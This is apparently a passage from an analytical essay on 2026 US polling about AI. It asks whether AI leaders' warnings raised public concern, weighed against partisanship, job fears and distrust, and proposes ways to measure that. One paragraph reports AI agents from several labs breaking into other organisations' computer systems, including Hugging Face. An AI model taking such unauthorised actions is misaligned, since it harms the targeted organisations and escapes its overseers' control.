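In late 2024, Democrats still trusted AI more than Republicans did. According to Rutgers, 56% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals worried that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

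The obvious explanation is President Trump. He dismissed the warnings within a day, and Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that Democrats had "seized on" his resistance to regulation as a line of attack in the midterm campaign. Voters often follow their own party's leaders on subjects they know little about. If Amodei made people in both parties more worried and Trump then reassured Republicans, the two effects could cancel out in the national average, leaving the 71% unchanged from May.

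These polls cannot separate the two effects, because fieldwork for all of them began after Trump had spoken. The liberal shift since 2023 also suggests that the parties had been moving apart for some time. Even so, a flat average does not mean that the warnings changed nothing.

However, neither party had a clear lead on the issue. Labow found that 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% thought neither would do a good job. And 54% of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast, despite the president's position.

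### Worried about AI, voting on prices

Jain's headline in the magazine The Argument was that a quarter of voters think AI could end humanity "and don't care". The magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters polled, did not name AI.

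This measures salience, so "don't care" overstates it. A mother who can't afford this month's rent may put housing and food prices first and still lie awake thinking about AI. Some respondents may also have thought extinction likely but centuries away, or believed that voting could do nothing about it. Others may not have meant their answer very seriously, since telling a pollster that the world will probably end has no consequences for the respondent.

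Public concern looks very different when pollsters ask people directly whether something is important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most things sound important when a pollster reads them out one at a time. Pollsters can learn which issues come to mind first only by making people choose between them or name one themselves.

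Forecasters overestimated how prominent AI would be in the public's mind by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's review of their predictions. People who forecast AI as a hobby or a job hear about it often, and it is natural for them to assume that others do too.

The warnings in September do not seem to have made AI the public's top issue. In the Economist/YouGov poll of October 2–5, inflation was still the top issue, as it had been for four years, and more people than ever chose it (YouGov, *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue*, 2026). In the same poll, 71% of voters said AI was advancing too quickly. At the end of October, Saad (2026) found in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran mattered most to voters in deciding how to vote in the midterm elections.

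AI could still have become more important to voters without reaching the top of these lists. A rise from 6% to 12% of voters in four months would be remarkable, but it would leave AI far behind inflation and fall far short of the "sudden surge of public and congressional outrage" that Berkowitz described on the day of Amodei's essay. Members of Congress and journalists follow AI much more closely than most voters do, so their outrage is easy to mistake for the public's.

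AI did feature in the midterm campaign, partly through data centres, the warehouses of computers that run it. Ortutay and Sanders note that these were prominent in major races. In March, Quinnipiac had found that Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 65% to 24%. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. A candidate could win votes by opposing a data centre even where few voters had heard of Coxon.

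### Other reasons to worry

Even if a pollster had found a large rise in concern in September, the leaders' warnings would be only one possible cause. Several others were present at the same time, some of them for much longer.

The incidents' effect on public concern is the hardest to separate from that of the warnings. Hendrix describes AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta breaking into other organisations' computer systems over several months. Amodei built his essay around one of these incidents, the break-in at Hugging Face. A person who read about the break-in and then about Amodei's alarm might have worried just as much without hearing from him. Jensen Huang also announced that month that AGI had arrived, which probably alarmed some people even though he did not mean it as a warning.

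Fear for jobs had grown well before the warnings. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Among people with jobs, the share concerned that AI might make their own work obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found a similar increase of seven points in a year, to 27% of workers. When Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, after the September warnings, he said his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. A poll that asks whether AI is moving too fast can't distinguish people with his concern from people who fear extinction.

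More Americans were also using AI. Quinnipiac found that the share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March 2026. Using AI might reassure people, or it might worry them by showing how much of their work it can do. The evidence for either effect is weak. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. But well-informed people also follow the news more, so their concern may not come from using AI.

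Americans also worried less about the danger Amodei stressed, autonomous AI agents harming humanity, than about people using AI to do so. When Quinnipiac asked in September which worried them more, 33% chose agents and 52% chose people. If the essay had shaped how the public thought about AI, more of them would probably have chosen agents. But Quinnipiac did not ask the question in August, when the share choosing agents may have been even lower.

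Distrust of the messengers could have weakened the message. In May, CBS News found that 78% of Americans thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI partly to give themselves more power. In the September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have been both distrustful and concerned (73 + 74 − 100). Some of them may have believed Amodei because a warning seemed to go against his interests. Others may have been frightened because people they distrusted were in charge of something dangerous, in which case his essay would only have confirmed what they already thought.

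### How to isolate the leaders' words

The simplest method would be to take a survey that was already under way when Amodei published his essay, and compare people who answered on September 10 and 11 with those who answered on September 12, before Trump replied. Both groups would have known about the incidents and Coxon, and would have differed mainly in whether they could have read the essay.

Few surveys are large enough to show whether public concern rose after a warning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change on a question that divides people evenly, researchers would need one sample of about 1,570 people before the warning and another after it, each larger than Quinnipiac's entire September sample. They would also need to finish the interviews within a couple of days, but many people take longer than that to hear the news.

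Reinterviewing the same people would require a smaller sample. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its core questions about AI in February and March and again in June and July, surveying about 1,300 adults each time (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). With a third wave in the autumn, researchers could see whether opinion moved faster after September than before. If they reinterviewed earlier respondents and asked which warnings they had heard, they could also compare each person's answers with those she gave in the summer. People who hear such warnings differ from people who don't, but comparing changes would at least remove differences in how worried they were to begin with.

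A comparison with Britain could help show whether American politics caused any rise in American concern. Britons heard the same warnings and read about the same incidents, but they had no midterm elections and less reason to side with or against Trump. If worry about catastrophe rose by about as much in Britain as in the United States, the American campaign would be an unlikely cause. The comparison still wouldn't show whether the rise came from what Amodei wrote or from the incidents he was writing about.

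Only an experiment could do that. Researchers could give everyone the same account of the Hugging Face break-in, then randomly assign them to see a warning from Amodei, the same warning from a university scientist, or no warning. Half of the warnings could include the 6-to-12-month date and half the request for a slowdown, in every combination. Asking separately when people expect AGI, how worried they are, and whether the government should act this year would show which of these views each part of the message changes. The experiment would probably understate the effect of the real event, because participants wouldn't hear Musk and Altman agree the same afternoon or friends discuss the warning at dinner.
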